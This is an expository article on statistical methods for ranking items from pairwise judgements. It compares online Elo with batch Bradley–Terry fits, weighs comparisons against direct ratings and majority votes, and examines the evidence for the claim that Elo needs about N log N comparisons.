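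The difference was smaller on real data. Haak and Schaer used language models to judge 3,673 news sentences that experts had labelled as biased or unbiased. To separate the two classes, they used the starting score as the cutoff for Elo and zero for the batch fit. With 24 rounds of pairwise comparisons, Elo matched 79.0% of the expert labels and the batch fit 79.6%. In a cheaper design, a model ranked ten sentences at a time, which gave 45 comparisons per ranking. Using the batch fit instead of Elo in this design raised the stronger model's accuracy from 77.9% to 80.3% and the weaker model's from 76.3% to 78.4%. On a second dataset, with graded labels, it raised the stronger model's correlation with the labels from 0.510 to 0.537 but slightly lowered the weaker model's, from 0.349 to 0.346.

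The 2026 test on 9,789 items, mentioned in the previous section, seems at first to show that none of this matters. Each item had about 40 comparisons, each decided by a panel of five language models. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* gives the agreement with human ratings for different orders and step sizes:

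| Change to the Elo run | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---:|
| Ten random orders, K = 32 | 78.76% on average |
| Reverse order, K = 32 | 78.71% |
| All comparisons within the same person first, K = 32 | 78.57% |
| Ten random orders, K = 8 | 78.02% on average |
| Ten random orders, K = 64 | 78.96% on average |
| Ten random orders, K = 128 | 78.93% on average |

The results from the ten random orders at K = 32 had a standard deviation of only 0.026 percentage points. But the measure covers 45.6 million pairs of items, and many are far enough apart that no reordering would swap them. Among the close pairs, a new order corrects some rankings and worsens others, so the total can stay the same while individual items move. The language models also disagree with people about some items, and reordering can't remove that disagreement.

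The test also compared Elo only with Elo, so it doesn't contradict Haak and Schaer's finding that a batch fit ranks items better. Researchers who need only a broad ranking of thousands of items can worry less about the order of judgements. Those who want to publish a top ten, or the chance that one item beats another, should check how much those results change when the judgements are shuffled.

### Why Chatbot Arena changed its method

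Chatbot Arena is a website where users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The research group LMSYS launched it in 2023 with ordinary Elo ratings. In a later demonstration, the project recalculated the ratings with the votes in reverse order, and *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) describes the resulting shifts as substantial.

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains why the group changed its method. LMSYS had tried to find a K small enough to keep ratings stable but large enough for new models to rise quickly. It then averaged Elo scores over 1,000 random orders, which made them stable. But it based its confidence intervals on the spread across those runs, which made them too wide because the spread measured the uncertainty of a single run rather than that of the average.

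In December 2023, with over 130,000 votes on more than 40 models, LMSYS switched from Elo to a Bradley–Terry fit, giving two reasons. A central database held every vote, so LMSYS didn't need to update ratings one result at a time. Most of the models also didn't change, so an old vote was as informative as a new one.

With K = 32 and evenly matched pairs, each further comparison reduces the weight of an item's earlier results by about 4.6% (see the table of K values), so the rating is only about as precise as an average of the last 40 or so results, however long the run. One version of GPT-4 on the December leaderboard had 11,944 votes, and a batch fit weights them all equally. A batch fit therefore helps most when items have hundreds or thousands of comparisons each, unless the Elo run uses a very small K or averages its ratings.

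LMSYS found that the average scores from the two methods were very similar and the rankings almost the same, as one would expect after averaging 1,000 Elo runs. The main improvement was in the confidence intervals, which were now visibly wider for models with fewer votes. To calculate them, LMSYS drew random samples from the full set of votes, with repeats allowed, refitted the model to each sample and measured how much the scores varied. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source software behind the site's later leaderboards, still fits the Bradley–Terry model but calculates the intervals with a formula. Together with other changes, this made it more than 30 times as fast as the older code.

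### When "Elo" means a batch fit

Scores called "Elo" may come from a batch fit rather than the original Elo method. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper on the site, uses the Bradley–Terry model, and other projects have copied its procedure while calling the results Elo scores. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models by votes on their answers to questions about scientific literature, fits a Bradley–Terry model and reports the coefficients as Elo ratings. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual models, distinguishes "Standard Elo" from "MLE Elo", where MLE stands for maximum-likelihood estimate. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) uses both methods, adding the batch fit because Elo depends on the order of the match-ups.

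In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) fit a Bradley–Terry model but call the results Elo scores "for ease of understanding". They gave AI agents 240 freelance projects, such as designing a product or editing a video, and asked people which of two agents' work came closer to completing the project. They also compared each agent's work with a human professional's. They fitted the model to all these preferences together, scaled the scores so that a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, and set the human baseline at 1,000. The highest-scoring agent, Manus, had 509 points.

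Gaps between scores on this scale convert to win probabilities by the same formula as chess ratings, but the scores are calculated without K, a starting rating or a sequence of updates. A study that reports a value of K usually used online updates, while one that reports a maximum-likelihood or logistic-regression fit usually used a batch method. The scale also needs checking, because Bradley–Terry software often returns scores in natural log-odds units rather than Elo points.

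A batch fit also doesn't guarantee that the converted probabilities are right. Manus's score implies a 5.6% chance against the human baseline, but evaluators judged only 2.5% of its projects to be at least as good as the human work. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures are 3.3% and 0.8%. Each agent's single score has to fit its comparisons with other agents as well as with people, and here the scores overstate the agents' chances against people.

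### When online Elo is still useful

Elo is most useful when someone needs scores before the judging ends. The toxicity team could update its ratings after each judgement, see which comments' ratings are still changing, and use the ratings to choose the next pairs. Haak and Schaer used Elo ratings to choose pairs, then produced the second set of scores with a batch fit at the end. Keeping a record of every judgement makes the batch fit possible with almost no extra work.

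Elo also suits items whose strength changes, such as chess players, because the fixed K that causes permanent fluctuation also lets ratings follow those changes. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* shows that, because each update is a gradient step, Elo's average prediction loss with suitable step sizes approaches that of the best fixed set of Bradley–Terry scores chosen with hindsight. This holds even if the true strengths change or the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, but the guarantee is weak if no single set of scores fits the data well.

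The same study found that the model was wrong in all eight datasets it tested, including chess, tennis and Chatbot Arena votes, but Elo often predicted the next result better than more flexible systems. In tennis, with about 52 matches per player, Elo's average log loss (lower is better) was 0.624, compared with 0.637 for a system with several numbers per player and 0.682 for one that tracked every pair separately. In the card game Hearthstone, with only 27 competitors and over 4,600 games each, both flexible systems did better than Elo. These results favour a single score per item when data are sparse. They don't show that Elo is better than a batch fit, which also uses a single score and wasn't tested.

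A batch fit can sometimes handle items that change, too, if someone knows when the change happened. When LMSYS switched to a batch fit, it rated the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 separately instead of pooling their votes. The March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a difference that the pooled score had hidden.

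## Are comparisons more accurate than direct ratings or majority votes?

Instead of comparing pairs, the toxicity team could ask judges to rate each comment from 0 to 100, or have them vote on whether each comment is toxic and take the majority. People usually make fewer mistakes when comparing two items than when rating them one at a time, but a comparison gives less information than a rating and requires the judge to read two items. The task determines which format gives better scores for the same money.

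### What a comparison leaves out and what it cancels

A rating from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, while a comparison without ties has two and so carries at most one bit of information. The comparison shows that comment A is more toxic than comment B, but not by how much.

A comparison removes the effect of differences in how judges use the rating scale. Suppose a strict judge would rate comments A and B 70 and 60 for toxicity, and a lenient judge would rate them 45 and 35. If the lenient judge rates only A and the strict judge rates only B, B looks more toxic, although both judges think A is worse. Either judge would pick A in a direct comparison, because a judge's severity affects both comments equally. Yes/no votes have the same weakness as ratings, since a judge with a low threshold may call both comments toxic and a judge with a high threshold may call neither toxic.

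These differences can be large even among experts. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to judge 150 paintings in both formats. Although the specialists could look at reference paintings for each score on the five-point scale, one gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time and another did so 81% of the time.

Ratings are sure to be at least as good as comparisons only if people compare two items by first rating each one in their heads. In that case, anyone could work out a judge's comparisons by checking which rating is higher, so the ratings would contain everything the comparisons do, and more.

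### Are individual comparisons more accurate?

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested that assumption on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They ran seven experiments with 100 people each. They randomly assigned each person either a form that asked for numbers or one that showed the same questions in pairs and asked which answer was larger. They then turned the numbers into choices by comparing each person's consecutive answers, counting a tie as half an error.

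| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, ratings | Median time, comparisons | Median time, ratings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
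| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparisons had the lower error rate in every task. For city distances, the numerical answers ordered the pairs barely better than chance. The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their "errors" are disagreements between people. These two tasks are the most similar to judging toxicity, and the advantage of comparisons in them was only five and two percentage points.

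Each converted choice used two answers from the same person, so a constant tendency to guess high or low cancelled out in both formats. The remaining difference suggests that people compare more accurately than they estimate. The times are harder to interpret because they cover the whole form. If each item appeared in only one pair, the comparison form needed half as many answers. The time per answer would then be about the same in both formats for circles and piano notes, but longer for comparisons of taglines.

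In exam marking, by contrast, Benton and Gallacher (2018) found that comparing had no advantage over marking once the number of judgements and the statistical method were the same. Their paper, *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, used 150 English essays that 17 examiners had all marked and that another group had compared in random pairs. They replaced each real comparison with a pseudo-comparison, in which the essay with the higher mark from one of the 17 examiners won. The resulting scores predicted the students' results in other English assessments about as well as scores from the real comparisons did.

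One likely reason for the difference is that the examiners had experience and a detailed mark scheme, while few crowd workers have any practice at estimating distances in miles. A detailed scheme doesn't always help, though. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to judge legal documents that an AI model had written at three intended levels of quality. When lawyers compared two documents, they preferred the higher-level one 66.9% of the time. When they scored documents against a rubric, a list of criteria experts had written for the task, the higher-level document scored higher 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes and the median rubric score took 4.7 minutes.

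Two details weaken this evidence for comparisons. About three quarters of the rubric's criteria gave the same points to documents of different quality, so an improved rubric might have done much better. The better documents also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 more pairs after reversing which document was longer, and estimated that length accounted for about two thirds of the original preference above chance. If the same share applies to the overall result, the 66.9% falls to about 56%, close to the rubric's figure. Some of the preference for longer documents may reflect real quality, since careful legal analysis often takes more words.

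### How much accuracy makes up for the missing information

Shah and colleagues also compared the two formats mathematically. Suppose a study collects n judgements of N items, spread evenly. If ratings have independent noise with standard deviation σ_r, the smallest mean squared error per item that any method can guarantee is

Nσ_r²/n

For comparisons under Thurstone's Case V, where the noise in the difference between two items has standard deviation σ_c, this error is between two constant multiples of Nσ_c²/n. This holds when n is large and every pair is compared equally often. The errors of both formats depend on N and n in the same way, so each needs a fixed number of judgements per item to keep the average error fixed. Neither format gains an advantage as the collection grows, and the choice between them depends on the noise in each judgement.

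The theorem doesn't determine how much less noisy comparisons must be. Its constants depend on how far apart the items are, and even in the most favourable case the upper limit is 400,000 times the lower one.

A rough calculation gives a more useful answer for items that are close together. Let σ be the noise in a judge's impression of one item, and let τ be the standard deviation of severity between judges. If a different judge gives each rating, its variance is σ² + τ². A comparison has noise from two impressions, 2σ², but no severity term. It also informs two scores at once, which halves the error per item. Recording only the winner, without the size of the difference, multiplies the error by π/2 when the items are nearly equal. The errors per item are therefore about

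ratings: (σ² + τ²)N/n

comparisons: (π/2)σ²N/n ≈ 1.57σ²N/n

If both kinds of judgement take the same time, comparisons are better when τ is more than about 0.76σ. If a comparison takes twice as long because the judge has to read two texts, τ must exceed about 1.46σ for comparisons to be better. If a comparison takes half as long, comparisons are better even when all judges are equally severe.

Ratings do better than comparisons when items are far apart. If two items are equally good, knowing only which one won gives 64% of the information that the noisy difference between their ratings would give. If the true gap is twice the standard deviation of the noise in that difference, knowing the winner gives only 13%, because almost everyone picks the same item.

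Shah and colleagues compared the final scores from the two formats in three of their tasks. They repeatedly drew five people from each format, estimated the scores, and rescaled both the estimates and the true answers to run from −1 to 1. For city distances, the mean squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with ratings. For spelling mistakes, where the two formats had similar error rates, ratings were slightly better, at 0.350 against 0.358. But comparisons ranked the spelling texts more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.277 against 0.129. There is therefore more reason to use comparisons when a study needs only a ranking than when it needs the sizes of the gaps between items.

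### Comparisons against three votes per item

Narimanzadeh and colleagues simulated both comparisons and yes/no votes. In their model, a rater perceives an item's toxicity as a weighted sum of its features, such as profanity. The weights differ between raters, so perceptions of the same item vary around its true score. A rater votes "toxic" if the perceived toxicity exceeds a personal threshold. In a comparison, the rater picks the item with the higher perceived toxicity, or calls a tie if the difference is below a cutoff. Both formats use the same perceptions, so the model doesn't assume that comparing is easier.

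The basic simulation had 100 raters and 512 items, whose true scores had a standard deviation of 1. The noise in perception, the spread of thresholds and the cutoff for ties were all 0.5. Each item received three votes, 1,536 in total, and the majority decided its label. The other method ran Elo on random pairs and labelled items with ratings above zero as positive. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high when a method finds most of the truly positive items and produces few false positives.

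Comparisons had the largest advantage over majority votes when raters' thresholds differed widely. When perception was noisier, or when spammers answered at random, the two methods did about equally well with 1,536 judgements each. In those cases, comparisons were better only when the study used more comparisons than votes.

That test favors comparisons, because a team with more money could also buy more votes. In another simulation, Narimanzadeh and colleagues increased both together, and comparisons remained ahead, though by slightly less as the votes per item increased. But the thresholds in that simulation varied as much as the items, so the advantage at equal numbers seems to come mainly from removing thresholds. Comparisons also require twice as much reading at equal numbers, since 1,536 comparisons show each item six times on average, while three votes per item show it three times.

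Accuracy rose as the cutoff for calling a tie increased to 0.8, because a tie records that two items are similar. Larger cutoffs reduced accuracy. With a cutoff of 2, raters would call a tie about half the time when comparing an item at the 16th percentile with one at the 84th.

This evidence comes from a model, and the researchers didn't repeat the contest with people. Their experiment with Twitter conversations, covered in the next section, tested how the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of items, and had no independent measure of the truth.

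### Elo reproduces a bias that judges share

Comparisons remove the effect of a judge's general severity, but not of a prejudice against particular items. Crowd workers, for example, tend to rate comments as more toxic when they contain terms related to race or LGBTQ people. If most judges react this way, those comments will win more comparisons for toxicity and get higher Elo ratings. Collecting more judgements makes the ratings more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

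Narimanzadeh and colleagues simulated bias by giving about half the items an irrelevant feature that lowered their perceived strength by 0.78 on average. Majority voting and comparisons both labelled too many of these items negative, but the error was smaller with comparisons. The researchers concluded that majority voting, unlike comparisons, inflates the bias.

Much of this difference probably comes from where Elo puts zero. Without random noise, majority voting would label about 22% of the affected items positive, compared with 50% of the others. Elo keeps the average rating at zero, so the same penalty is split between the two groups, with the affected items rated 0.39 too low and the others 0.39 too high. About 35% of the affected items and 65% of the others would then be labeled positive. The affected items look less biased, but the gap between the groups is 30 percentage points instead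 of 28. The researchers measured errors only on the affected items, so they did not count the errors that Elo adds to the others.

### What an hour of judging buys

A fair comparison of the formats needs an outside measure of the truth and a record of the judges' time. Clark, Howard and colleagues (2018) had both in *Why rate when you could compare?*, which used photographs of 82 men whose grip strength and body size were known. In the laboratory, 56 students rated how strong each man looked on a seven-point Likert scale and also picked the stronger man in 82 random pairs. The researchers used their EloChoice software to run Elo on 100 different orders of the choices and averaged the results.

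| Scores | Judges | Correlation with grip strength | Correlation with body size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average rating | 56 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Averaged Elo | 56 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Bradley–Terry | 56 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Average rating | 28 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Averaged Elo | 28 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

Elo scores from 28 judges matched the men's measurements as well as ratings from 56. Each comparison showed two photographs, so both groups viewed 4,592 photographs in total. The comparisons took about 44% as long as the ratings, because judges saw a pair for two seconds before they could answer, the same as for a single photograph, and then took 0.64 seconds to choose, compared with 1.00 second to rate. A second study with 96 people online found a similar advantage for Elo scores on grip strength, with a correlation of 0.43 against 0.38 for ratings, but almost none on body size, at 0.62 against 0.61.

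The averaged Elo scores and the Bradley–Terry scores were almost identical, with a correlation above 0.999. The Bradley–Terry fit took 17 minutes and EloChoice took three seconds, but the fitting software caused this difference, since the iteration in the previous section needs very little arithmetic for 82 items.

In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) had 15 examiners judge English essays by 16-year-olds in several formats. For a quick rating, an examiner chose a broad level for content and another for technical accuracy, without deciding on an exact mark. A quick rating took 3.1 minutes per essay, a comparison took 3.7 minutes, and a normal detailed mark took 8.9 minutes. The last column of the table gives the correlation with the students' marks for a similar essay in another exam.

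| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Quick rating | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Comparison | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Detailed mark | 1 | 149 | not measured | 0.60–0.64 |
| Quick rating | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Comparison | 6 | 183 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Comparison | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Three quick ratings per essay did as well as ten comparisons in about half the time. The examiners judged different essays in each format, and the two formats' correlations did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The reliability figures are also on different scales. Still, these results don't justify spending about twice as long on comparisons.

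In the study of Chinese paintings, ratings also did better once time is included. The average agreement between specialists' rankings was higher for comparisons (0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for ratings (0.697), but the comparisons took 108 hours and the ratings took seven. Rankings from one specialist's comparisons had an average correlation of 0.860 with the whole panel's ranking from comparisons. Three specialists' ratings had a correlation of 0.910 with the panel's ranking from ratings, and took about a fifth of the time.

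Two smaller studies found no consistent advantage either. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people agreed more when they compared captions, but were not significantly faster. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), comparisons matched other people's judgements better for some raters and worse for others.

### When ratings are the better purchase

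Ratings are a good choice when the same trained judges each rate many items, because the study can then estimate how severe each judge is and correct for it. Benton and Gallacher subtracted each examiner's average mark and divided by the examiner's standard deviation, which removed almost half of the advantage that random comparisons had over single marks. In the rough calculation above, a perfect correction makes τ zero, and a study would then need 57% more comparisons than ratings for the same accuracy. The correction works best if the study assigns items to judges at random, because otherwise a judge who got the worst items would seem harsher than they are.

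Ratings also work better when items are long or few judgements are available. A judge can give an essay a usable score after reading it once, while a handful of comparisons per essay leaves its position very uncertain. The workload matters most in national exams. In *Could comparative judgement replace traditional exam marking?*, the exam board AQA considers comparisons probably impractical for an English exam with over a million scripts.

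Some studies need information that comparisons can't provide. A rubric shows which criteria a document failed, which matters if its author can appeal or has to improve it. Comparisons alone also can't set an absolute cut-off, so Zhao and colleagues used them to order the paintings, then fixed the scale using ratings that the specialists agreed on for three to six paintings per group.

Shah and colleagues recommend a pilot in which judges try both formats on items with known answers. The toxicity team has no such answers, but it could test each format on two separate groups of judges, spending the same number of hours on each format. It could then see which format gives more similar rankings in the two groups. Its comments are short and its judges untrained, so comparisons have a good chance of giving the more similar rankings. The pilot would not detect a prejudice that both groups share,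 which could make their rankings more alike.

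## Where does the N log N claim come from, and what did the experiment show?

The claim that Elo needs about N log N random comparisons comes from a 2023 paper by Narimanzadeh and colleagues. They tested it on simulated judgements of up to 32,768 items and on 1,640 real judgements of 41 Twitter conversations. In both tests, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grew more slowly than the number of possible pairs. Neither test shows whether the number needed grew as N log N or in proportion to N.

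### What the accuracy score measures

Both tests asked for a yes/no split, with each item labelled as above or below the middle. The F1 score combines two measures of how good such labels are. Precision is the share of the items labelled positive that really are positive, and recall is the share of the truly positive items that the method finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

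Suppose a method labels 20 of 40 comments as the more toxic half, and 16 of those 20 are correct. Precision and recall are both 80%, so F1 is 0.8, and eight of the 40 comments have the wrong label. F1 equals the share of correct labels when half the items are positive and the method labels half of all items positive. Coin flips would score about 0.5, and labelling everything positive would score 0.67.

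A fixed F1 allows more mistakes as the collection grows. An F1 of 0.9 means about four wrong labels among 40 items, but about 3,300 among 32,768. F1 also ignores the order within each half. A method that split 40 comments perfectly and then shuffled each half would score 1 but put about a quarter of all pairs in the wrong order. The N log N claim is therefore about sorting most items into the correct half, not about producing a complete ranking.

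### How the simulated curves collapse

Narimanzadeh and colleagues ran the simulation for 2,048, 4,096, 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 items, using the model of judges, the random pairs and the cut at zero described in the previous section. For each number of items, N, they plotted F1 against the number of comparisons, n, up to about two million. The vertical axis covers scores from 0.65 to 1.

This gives five separate curves, because a larger collection needs more comparisons to reach the same F1. When the researchers divided the number of comparisons by N log N and plotted the curves again, all five coincided.

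If the curves coincide after this division, F1 depends only on the ratio n/(N log N). Any target score then corresponds to one value of the ratio, say x, and the number of comparisons needed is

n = x × N log N

For example, if a target corresponds to x = 2 with natural logarithms, reaching it takes about 31,000 comparisons for 2,048 items and 681,000 for 32,768. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the test, because changing it stretches all the curves equally.

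Physicists call this method data collapse and have long used it to study how a system's behaviour depends on its size. Bhattacharjee and Seno, in *A Measure of data-collapse for scaling*, trace it to Rushbrooke's observation that the coexistence curves of many simple systems could be made to fall on a single curve. The method is convenient because it doesn't require a formula for the curve. Here, the researchers only had to know that F1 rises with the number of comparisons in the same way for every N.

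The collapse of the curves when divided by N log N supports that divisor over N only if dividing by N would leave the curves visibly apart. Narimanzadeh and colleagues show the original curves and the curves divided by N log N, but not the curves divided by N.

### Forty-one conversations about the climate

The human test used 41 Twitter conversations from February 2019 to September 2021. Each involved at least three users and began with a post containing at least one of 13 keywords or 36 hashtags related to climate science, climate action or climate scepticism. The researchers formed all 820 possible pairs and asked crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which conversation in a pair showed more disagreement among its participants. Workers could also call the two equal.

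Two workers judged each pair, making 1,640 judgements. No worker could judge more than 50 pairs, so at least 33 people took part. Workers earned $0.20 per judgement, or $328 in total. The researchers expected each judgement to take about a minute, but eight workers' reviews gave a median time of 44.5 seconds, or about $16 an hour. To keep the task short, the page showed at most five direct replies to the first post, along with the replies to those, in random order. It also replaced the users' names and pictures with random ones.

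The resulting order looks sensible at the top and bottom. The top-ranked conversation began with a post accusing climate scientists of having political agendas and became an argument about whether masks work. The conversation in 40th place began with someone welcoming snow in New York after two years in a tropical climate.

The researchers had only one set of 41 conversations, so they created smaller collections from it. They picked a subset of N conversations, where N was 25, 30, 35 or 40, and removed every judgement that involved a conversation outside the subset. They then drew random samples of different sizes from the remaining judgements, ran Elo on each sample and labelled the conversations. They repeated this many times for each N.

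The human data had no true labels, so the researchers calculated Elo ratings from all 1,640 judgements and treated a conversation as truly controversial if its rating was above the median of its subset. The F1 scores on this plot range from 0.60 to 0.95. The four curves also collapsed onto one another after division by N log N.

Narimanzadeh and colleagues estimate from the collapsed curve that reaching an F1 of 0.8 for 1,000 conversations would take close to 16,000 comparisons, which is 2.3 times N log N with natural logarithms. By the same formula, 40 conversations would need about 342 comparisons, or about 17 judgements of each.

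### Accuracy doesn't require judging every pair

The researchers presented their result as a correction to earlier work, which had assumed that the number of comparisons must grow as N². The table compares three growth laws over the range of each test. Each figure is the number of comparisons needed divided by the number needed for the smallest collection.

| Test | N | Growth as N | Growth as N log N | Growth as N² |
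|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulated | 2,048 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Simulated | 4,096 | 2 | 2.2 | 4 |
| Simulated | 8,192 | 4 | 4.7 | 16 |
| Simulated | 16,384 | 8 | 10.2 | 64 |
| Simulated | 32,768 | 16 | 21.8 | 256 |
| Human | 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human | 30 | 1.2 | 1.27 | 1.44 |
| Human | 35 | 1.4 | 1.55 | 1.96 |
| Human | 40 | 1.6 | 1.83 | 2.56 |

The simulation rules out quadratic growth for this task. If the task had needed N² comparisons, dividing by N log N would have left the curves for the largest and smallest collections separated by a factor of almost twelve along the horizontal axis, too far apart to mistake for a collapse. With 32,768 items, two million comparisons also cover less than 0.4% of the 537 million possible pairs. The human data are weaker evidence, because quadratic growth would have separated those curves by only about 40%.

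A second simulation gave a similar result. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) gave 100 items known scores and compared several methods of choosing pairs and estimating the scores. Judging all 4,950 pairs once gave estimates that correlated at about 0.96 with the true scores. Other methods, including Elo with random pairs, did about as well with the same number of comparisons, so covering every pair had no added benefit.

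Quadratic growth is still an obstacle for anyone who wants to compare every pair. In *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, Webb and Picinali (2025) give it as the reason complete comparisons are not feasible for large sets of audio recordings, and look for procedures that approximate the scores with fewer comparisons. This is compatible with the scaling test, which measured how many judgements were needed to reach a fixed F1.

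### N log N or plain N?

N log N growth is much harder to distinguish from linear growth. From 2,048 to 32,768 items, N grows 16-fold but log N grows only 1.36-fold. From 25 to 40 conversations, log N grows only 1.15-fold.

The human data can't distinguish N log N growth from linear growth. If 40 conversations need 342 comparisons for an F1 of 0.8, then 25 conversations should need 187 under N log N growth and 214 under linear growth, a difference of 27 on a horizontal axis that runs to about 800. The human curves are also far from independent, because only 41 different subsets of 40 conversations exist and any two of them share 39. Repeated subsampling reduces the random variation in the curves, but it can't show what would happen with new conversations or new workers.

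The simulation covers a wider range, and there are good reasons to expect the number of comparisons to grow in proportion to N there. A horizontal line in the simulated plots marks the F1 of labels from three-vote majorities. Every item gets three votes however large the collection is, and adding items increases the total work without making any one item harder to label, so this score doesn't depend on N.

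The same reasoning seems to apply to random comparisons. The accuracy of an item's rating depends on how often judges have compared it, how accurate its opponents' ratings are and how noisy the judges are. None of these changes much when the collection doubles, if the number of comparisons per item stays the same. The theorem by Shah and colleagues in the previous section implies that a fixed number of judgements per item keeps the average squared error of the scores within fixed limits.

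If plain N is the true law, dividing the number of comparisons by N log N should not make the curves coincide exactly. At the same point on the rescaled axis, each item in the largest collection has 36% more comparisons than each item in the smallest, so the largest collection's curve should be slightly higher. The error in a rating typically shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, and the share of items on the wrong side of zero shrinks at about the same rate. By this rough calculation, the largest collection would have an F1 of about 0.914 where the smallest has 0.900. That gap is only 4% of the height of the plot, so a reader could easily mistake the curves for a single one. The gap would be even smaller near the top of the plot, where all the curves flatten out.

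Other growth laws could pass the same visual test. Over the simulated range, N log N is within about 1% of a curve proportional to N^1.11, so distinguishing it from plain N means distinguishing an exponent of 1.11 from 1. *Avalanche Spatial Structure and Multivariable Scaling Functions* (2011), a physics study of how avalanches vary with size, similarly found that large changes in two exponents could mostly cancel and leave a similar-looking collapse. It therefore recommends automatic fits with estimates of systematic error over collapses judged by eye.

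Bhattacharjee and Seno argued that the quality of a collapse should not be judged by eye, and proposed a way to measure it. Their method takes each rescaled curve in turn as the reference and interpolates between its points. It then averages the distance from the reference to the points of all the other curves, wherever they overlap. A perfect collapse has an average distance of zero, so a computer can search for the scaling that minimizes this distance.

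In a test on a physical model, the method estimated two exponents known to be 1 in size as 0.997 ± 0.04 and 0.98 ± 0.06. That precision would be about enough to tell 1.11 from 1. The researchers also report that they got a poor collapse when they fitted power laws to a quantity that varied logarithmically, and the correct result once they switched to logarithms.

A later version of the idea also accounts for noise in the data. *Critical quench dynamics of Wegner's $\mathbb{Z}_2$ gauge model* (2026) divides the squared distance between each point and the shared curve by the variance expected from random error. An average near 1 means the remaining gaps are no larger than noise would produce. The same score could show whether the small gaps between the Elo curves after scaling by N log N, or by N, are more than noise.

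A simpler check is to find the number of comparisons at which F1 reaches 0.9 for each of the five simulated collections, then divide it by N. This ratio should stay level if the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to N, and rise by 36% from the smallest collection to the largest if it grows as N log N. Narimanzadeh and colleagues released their code and data, so the check requires no new judgements.

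The difference matters when planning a study. If 342 comparisons are enough for 40 conversations, then 1,000 conversations would need about 8,500 comparisons if the number grows in proportion to N, or about 16,000 if it grows in proportion to N log N.

Narimanzadeh and colleagues say that they have no mathematical proof of the N log N law and that one would be valuable. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti have since proved that Elo learns Bradley–Terry scores at a rate competitive with the best known methods. A logarithm does appear in the theory when every item, not just most of them, has to be scored well, as the next section explains.

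### The samples and the reference share judgements

The human test has another weakness, which would remain even with thousands of conversations. The reference labels came from all 1,640 judgements, and each sample was drawn from those same judgements, so a sample agrees with the reference partly because they share answers.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose every worker had chosen at random, so that the judgements contained no information about disagreement. Each conversation has 80 judgements in the full data, two for each of its 40 opponents. A sample of 342 comparisons among 40 conversations includes about 17 of those 80. Scoring each conversation by wins minus losses would give a correlation of about √(17/80), or 0.46, between the sample scores and the full scores. The two sets of scores would put about 65% of the conversations in the same half, whereas two independent sets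 of random answers would agree on only 50%. Agreement would rise to 75% with half the judgements and 100% with all of them.

The conversations came out in a sensible order, so the workers certainly didn't all choose at random. But an F1 of 0.8 in this test measures how well the labels match those based on all of these particular workers' answers, not how well they match what a large population of readers would say. The reference labels are themselves uncertain, especially for conversations near the median, where a few different answers could change the label.

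The overlap also affects the growth law, because the agreement it produces depends on how many of a conversation's 80 judgements are in the sample, and therefore on the number of comparisons per item. If the overlap were the only source of agreement, the curves for different N would line up when the number of comparisons is divided by N, rather than by N log N.

Narimanzadeh and colleagues explain that finding the population's average opinion would take a much larger survey, which they considered beyond the scope of their study. Their data allow a partial remedy, because two workers judged each pair. One answer per pair could go into the samples and the other into the reference, so that the two sets share no judgements. The reference would then be noisier, with 40 judgements per conversation instead of 80.

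### Later tests

Several later studies measured how score quality changes with the number of comparisons, but they don't settle how the number needed grows with N.

One strength of the simulation by Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos is that it compares the estimates with known true scores. It also covers a wide range, from 500 to 20,000 comparisons, with 100 repetitions. It shows how accuracy improves with more comparisons, but because it always uses 100 items, it doesn't show how the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of items.

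In their study of paintings, Zhao and colleagues tested Elo on incomplete sets of pairs. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, judged all 1,225 pairs of the 50 paintings in each category. The researchers then kept between 10% and 80% of the pairs and recalculated the Elo scores. With 612 pairs, the ranking had an average correlation of 0.986 with the ranking from all the pairs. This supports leaving out half the pairs in a collection of that size. But the sample contained half of the reference judgements, and by the calculation above, that overlap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.71 between scores from random answers. The number of paintings was again fixed.

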